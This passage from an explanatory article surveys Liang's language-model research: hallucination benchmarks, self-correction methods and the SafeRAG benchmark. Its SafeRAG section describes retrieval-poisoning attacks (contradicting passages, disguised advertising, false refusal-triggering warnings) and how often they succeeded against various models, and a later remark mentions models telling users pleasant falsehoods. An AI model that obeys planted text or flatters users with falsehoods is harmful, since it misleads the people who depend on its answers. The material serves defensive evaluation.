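Other Chinese tests suggest that models have improved a good deal since 2023. On C-FAITH, Zhang and colleagues found an overall hallucination rate of 45.19% for GPT-3.5, 28.88% for GPT-4 and 16.53% for GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The rate for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, was 17.52%. GPT-4o still hallucinated most when it had to write its own answer, at a rate of 25.17%, compared with 10.40% on multiple choice.

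Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Beware AI's Tall Tales*, compared 37 Chinese and American models in a Chinese-language setting. They scored each model out of 100 on factual accuracy and on faithfulness to the user's instructions and text. In the ranking published in the University of Hong Kong's announcement of the results, *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 came first, with 72 for facts and 100 for faithfulness. The best Chinese model, ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro, scored 57 and 88. Baichuan4-Turbo and GLM-Z1-Air, newer relatives of two models in the UHGEval table, were near the bottom.

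Small differences in that ranking are not very meaningful. Every faithfulness score is a multiple of four, as would happen if the test had only 25 equally weighted tasks. The large gap between the scores for facts and faithfulness is more reliable, because it appears in nearly all of the models. They had become good at keeping to a given text but still tended to invent facts when they had no source to consult, as in UHGEval.

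*PRISM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 somewhat later models, of which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest hallucination score, 13.90%. PRISM draws some of its questions from Chinese sources but is not a test of Chinese. It also counts broken formatting rules and failed reasoning as hallucination, so its percentages are not comparable with those from C-FAITH.

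## Collaborators and work since UHGEval

Most of Liang's research on language models since UHGEval comes from a partnership between his school at Renmin and the Institute for Advanced Algorithms Research (IAAR) in Shanghai. The group has studied whether a model can correct its own answers, and how outsiders can mislead a model that looks things up. Liang has also kept working on graphs, mostly with different collaborators.

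### The Renmin and IAAR group

Zhiyu Li was UHGEval's corresponding author, the contact for questions about the paper. Li, Feiyu Xiong and Bo Tang worked at IAAR, which built the program that scored fluency when Liang and colleagues chose texts for the benchmark. Shichao Song and Simin Niu worked in Liang's school at Renmin. All five listed these affiliations again in January 2025 in *SafeRAG* (Liang, Niu and colleagues, 2025), which presents a security test for systems that look up documents before they answer.

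Li may since have also joined MemTensor, which develops memory systems for AI. A profile named *Zhiyu Li* on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data, lists MemTensor membership. The name is common, so the profile could be another person's, but Li's newest papers are also about memory.

For 2023 to 2025, dblp lists ten works by both Liang and Li. Liang is first author on eight, whereas he had usually been second author in the years just before. The second author on all eight is from Renmin: Hanyu Wang on three, Song and Niu on two each, and Jiawei Yang on one. The first author is normally the person who did most of the work, but some groups list the senior professor first, so the order alone does not show how much Liang did. Li was corresponding author of SafeRAG and of the survey on self-correction described below, and so probably had a large part in running these projects.

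Liang's first work with Zhiyu Li appeared in November 2023, but their partnership may be older. Between 2015 and 2023, Liang published nine works with Aakas Zhiyuli, whose surname is "Zhiyu Li" run together. The last of these, BookGPT (May 2023), lists different institutions for Zhiyuli and Liang. Zhiyuli and Zhiyu Li may be the same person writing the name differently, but no source confirms this. dblp's *Zhiyu Li* page doesn't settle the question because it collects papers that the site has not assigned to a particular person. Zhiying Li, who works with Liang on medical recommendation, is a separate co-author.

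### Can a model check its own answers?

*Internal Consistency and Self-Feedback in Large Language Models* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2024) surveys methods that use disagreements among a model's answers to find and fix errors. A model that has invented an answer will often give a different one when asked again. The survey treats hallucination and poor reasoning as one problem because they are hard to tell apart. In its example, the small model Llama-3.1-8B answered that 1.11 is bigger than 1.9, and the answer alone isn't enough to tell whether the model hallucinated or reasoned poorly.

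They define internal consistency as agreement among several samples from one model for one question. The samples can be finished answers, or the next word or word fragment the model picks under different selection rules. Samples can also come from the numbers inside the model before it picks anything.

For finished answers, the calculation is simple. Liang and colleagues asked GPT-4o the same question five times and got 4, 3, 3, 3 and 4. The average is 3.4, and the variance, which is the average squared distance from it, is

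(0.6² + 0.4² + 0.4² + 0.4² + 0.6²) ÷ 5 = 0.24.

Consistency is then −0.24, and a model that gave the same answer every time would get the maximum, 0. Consistency can also be measured with entropy, which depends only on how often each answer appears. With the shares here, 60% and 40%, it is −0.971. Liang and colleagues call both measures "relatively trivial" and prefer methods that also help improve the answer. Neither measure uses the correct answer, so five identical wrong answers would also score 0.

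They also propose that consistency follows an "hourglass" pattern, in which it is low deep inside the model, high when the model picks a word, and low again in the finished answer. Their evidence comes from asking one small model a single question, how many full stops a string of punctuation contained. Early layers pointed to 0 and later ones to 4. Four of the five selection rules also gave 4. But when the model reasoned step by step in writing, four of its five answers were 3.

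This is too little evidence for a general pattern. The last two stages are equally consistent by Liang and colleagues' entropy measure, since each has four matching answers out of five. More interestingly, the most common answer changed from 4 to 3 once the model wrote out its reasoning. They suggest that the extra words interfere with a judgement the model has already formed.

"Self-Feedback" is their name for a two-step loop. In self-evaluation, the model compares its samples and produces a signal, such as a score or a written criticism. In self-update, it uses the signal to choose or rewrite an answer. Developers can also use the signal to train the model to give better answers.

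The simplest version is a majority vote. If a model gives the opening year of a bridge as 1937 four times and 1933 once, the vote selects 1937. Liang and colleagues report that this method raised accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems by about 17.9%.

They conclude that the loop makes models more consistent, but this is less informative than it sounds, because they mainly reviewed papers that had shown such an improvement. Whether the loop also makes models more correct is a harder question, for which they offer a hypothesis called "Consistency Is (Almost) Correctness". They argue that most training text is true, so making a model more certain will strengthen true answers more often than false ones.

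The hypothesis is plausible for facts that many texts state correctly, but Liang and colleagues support it with an argument, not an experiment. The hypothesis is weakest for common misconceptions, because if most of the training text has the wrong year for the bridge, a majority vote will remove the occasional right answer.

The survey also discusses failures that other researchers had already reported. Stechly et al. and Valmeekam et al. found that GPT-4 could not reliably check its own solutions to planning and graph-colouring puzzles and accepted many wrong ones. Huang et al. criticised the experiments behind several well-known methods. One method used outside information about the correct answers, which a user would not normally have. Another started from a poor prompt, and a better prompt would have produced a better answer without any revision.

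Liang and colleagues reply that many critics used tasks beyond what a model could have learned from its training text. That may explain the results on the puzzles, but it does not address Huang and colleagues' objections, which concern how the experiments were run. Liang and colleagues partly accept these objections, since they ask researchers to avoid experiments that require the correct labels in advance. Their reply is also hard to disprove, because a defender can always say after a failure that the task was beyond the model.

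Kamoi and colleagues had proposed a rule that self-correction depends on the task and can work where an answer is easy to check. For example, it is hard to combine four given numbers to make 24 but easy to check a proposed solution. Liang and colleagues think such distinctions complicate the field. Even so, Kamoi and colleagues' rule is more useful than a general hypothesis to someone deciding whether to trust a corrected answer.

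Two 2025 papers that Li co-wrote without Liang are relevant to the question. Both are listed on the *Zhiyu Li* author page of the ACL Anthology, the Association for Computational Linguistics' collection of papers. CARE-STaR trains a model on its own reasoning about instructions with several conditions, and rewards reasoning that leads to accurate answers. In three tests, it did better than ordinary training on examples. This supports using a model's own output to improve it, but the reward depends on accuracy, not just on agreement between answers. UBench tested how well 20 models handle uncertainty and concluded that step-by-step reasoning could make models more reliable, which is some evidence against a general rule that written reasoning spoils a model's first judgement.

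### SafeRAG and planted text

Another way to reduce hallucination is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A retriever searches a collection of documents for passages related to the user's question, a filter discards or shortens some of them, and a language model writes an answer from the rest. This should help with the weakness that UHGEval exposed, since the model no longer depends on its memory of old news. But the answer is only as good as the passages, and anyone who can add a document to the collection may be able to influence the answer.

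SafeRAG measures how well such systems cope with four kinds of planted text:

- repetitive passages that contain only part of the answer and crowd out the rest
- passages that contradict a true source
- advertising disguised as information
- false warnings meant to make the model refuse to answer

Liang and colleagues describe SafeRAG as the first Chinese benchmark for RAG security. They took news from August and September 2024 and used DeepSeek to write questions and pick out eight supporting sentences for each. They checked 110 of these sets by hand and kept 100. People with a background in journalism did the manual work, including writing the contradictions and the advertisements.

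For the retriever, the score is

retrieval accuracy = (share of good passages found + share of planted passages avoided) ÷ 2.

A retriever that finds 80% of the good passages and avoids 40% of the planted ones scores 60%. One that returned nothing would avoid every planted passage and still score 50%, so a middling score is not very reassuring.

Liang and colleagues scored the written answers by using DeepSeek to identify which statements on a list each answer supported or contradicted. Some of the statements were true and others contained deliberate errors. The researchers also calculated how often each type of attack failed, except for the repetitive passages. An attack failed if the planted claim, advertisement or refusal did not appear in the answer. The table shows these failure rates, so a higher figure means greater safety.

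| Model | Contradictions | Hidden advertising | False warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 69% | 38% | 17% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 72% | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-4 | 66% | 29% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 68% | 37% | 28% |
| Qwen 7B | 75% | 47% | 57% |
| Qwen 14B | 65% | 38% | 29% |
| Baichuan 13B | 87% | 59% | 100% |
| ChatGLM 6B | 55% | 27% | 100% |

Advertising got past most of the models more than half the time. Liang and colleagues also conclude that lighter models are safer than stronger ones such as GPT-4 and DeepSeek. The gap is large for false warnings, and a likely reason is that stronger models are better at following instructions, including those an attacker has planted.

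However, the conclusion does not hold for every attack. ChatGLM 6B, the smallest model, did worst against both contradictions and advertising. GPT-4o's answers scored best against repetitive passages, and Baichuan 13B's scored worst. With only about 100 questions for each attack, differences of a few points could be due to chance.

No filter worked best against every problem. One that shortens passages removed many advertisements and false warnings, but it also cut details the model needed to answer fully or to resolve a contradiction. Another, which checks passages for relevance, did little against advertisements or false warnings. Similarly, the type of retriever that handled repetition best was more vulnerable to contradictions.

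The test conditions were harsh. By default, half of the passages in the retrieval window were planted, one out of two in most tests and three out of six for repetitive text. Attacks were also most effective when Liang and colleagues inserted the text after the filter, where an outsider who can only publish a web page could not normally place it. In the repetition test, text placed in the document collection had roughly an even chance of never being retrieved. The results are good evidence that planted text can change answers, but weak evidence of how often this happens in practice.

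DeepSeek helped write the SafeRAG test, took it and marked the answers, much as GPT-4 had several roles in UHGEval. Liang and colleagues compared DeepSeek's marking with human judgements and found about 90% agreement or better on every measure, so bias in the marking is probably not a large problem.

SafeRAG covers only text, and only attacks that add text to the system, not tampering with the model itself. Research on the security of retrieval-augmented generation has grown quickly. In *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 135 works on attacks, defences and testing. They recommend standardised evaluation and more realistic targets, and SafeRAG would benefit especially from the latter.

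### Controlling, surveying and pruning

Two papers from 2024 are about controlled text generation, or making a model's output meet set conditions, such as a polite tone or a given topic. One presents a method based on "dynamic attribute graphs". Liang and colleagues cite it in the survey on self-correction as an example of more sophisticated ways for a model to select its next word. The other paper surveys the field. Hanyu Wang is second author on both.

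SurveyX, a preprint from February 2025, is about automating the writing of academic surveys with language models. The task is a demanding test of reliability, because a single invented finding or reference can mislead readers who rely on the survey. Liang also published a conference paper that year on using retrieval to generate citations in several languages.

Liang returned to pruning, a subject of his early career, with SEAP, a preprint from March 2025. Its full title describes the method as "training-free", meaning that it removes parts of a language model without retraining the rest. Like his earlier pruning papers, SEAP aims to get similar performance from less computation. The saving matters much more now because a large model may have billions of weights.

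### Graphs, medicine and the work of 2026

The partnership with IAAR accounts for less than half of Liang's recent output. dblp lists 19 journal and conference papers for 2024 and 2025, and Zhiyu Li is a co-author of six. The others include work on detecting fraudsters and other anomalies in graphs, mostly with Xiangping Zheng, Bo Wu or Hui Tang. Liang also continued to work with Sensen Zhang on knowledge graphs whose facts change over time. One of their 2025 papers, co-written with Li, combines such graphs with language models.

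Liang wrote the medical papers with Zhiying Li and Hongxun Jiang. One, from 2025, proposes a healthcare recommendation system intended to protect privacy and make its suggestions understandable. Another is about recommending doctors for online consultations that need more than one speciality. These uses are more sensitive than recommending books because a poor suggestion could delay treatment.

There is little evidence about Liang's work in 2026. A copy of dblp from March 2026 has no papers by Liang from that year, but bibliographies often add papers months late. The ACL Anthology's page for Zhiyu Li lists four papers from 2026, none of them by Liang. Three are about memory for AI systems, such as keeping a compact profile of a user over many conversations. The fourth tests whether models can build software in stages by reusing code they have already written. Xiong is a co-author of three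 of the four, and Song and Niu are not on any.

This does not necessarily mean the partnership has ended. Liang co-wrote only one of Li's eight papers on the same page for 2025, SafeRAG, while Niu co-wrote four. Li's group was evidently already working with Liang's colleagues on projects that did not involve him. The page also covers only one family of conferences and groups papers by author name, so it may include work by another Zhiyu Li.

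### Remarks on risk

SafeRAG, which Liang wrote with ten co-authors, includes a short statement on the risks of the research. They warn that a standard test could help attackers learn how developers check their systems and design attacks that the test would miss. They propose updating the attacks continually and widening the range of tests. They released the code anyway, which is common in security research because developers need to reproduce a weakness to fix it.

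In the survey on self-correction, Liang and colleagues think a reliable model should be truthful, know the limits of its knowledge and reveal its reasoning faithfully. They also think it should not lie, even when people reward it for pleasant falsehoods. Knowing the right answer isn't enough to meet that last condition, because a model could still give the answer its users prefer.

Both passages treat risk as a technical problem for researchers to solve, and neither proposes regulation. They are joint statements, so they are weaker evidence of Liang's own opinions than the preface to his 2020 textbook.
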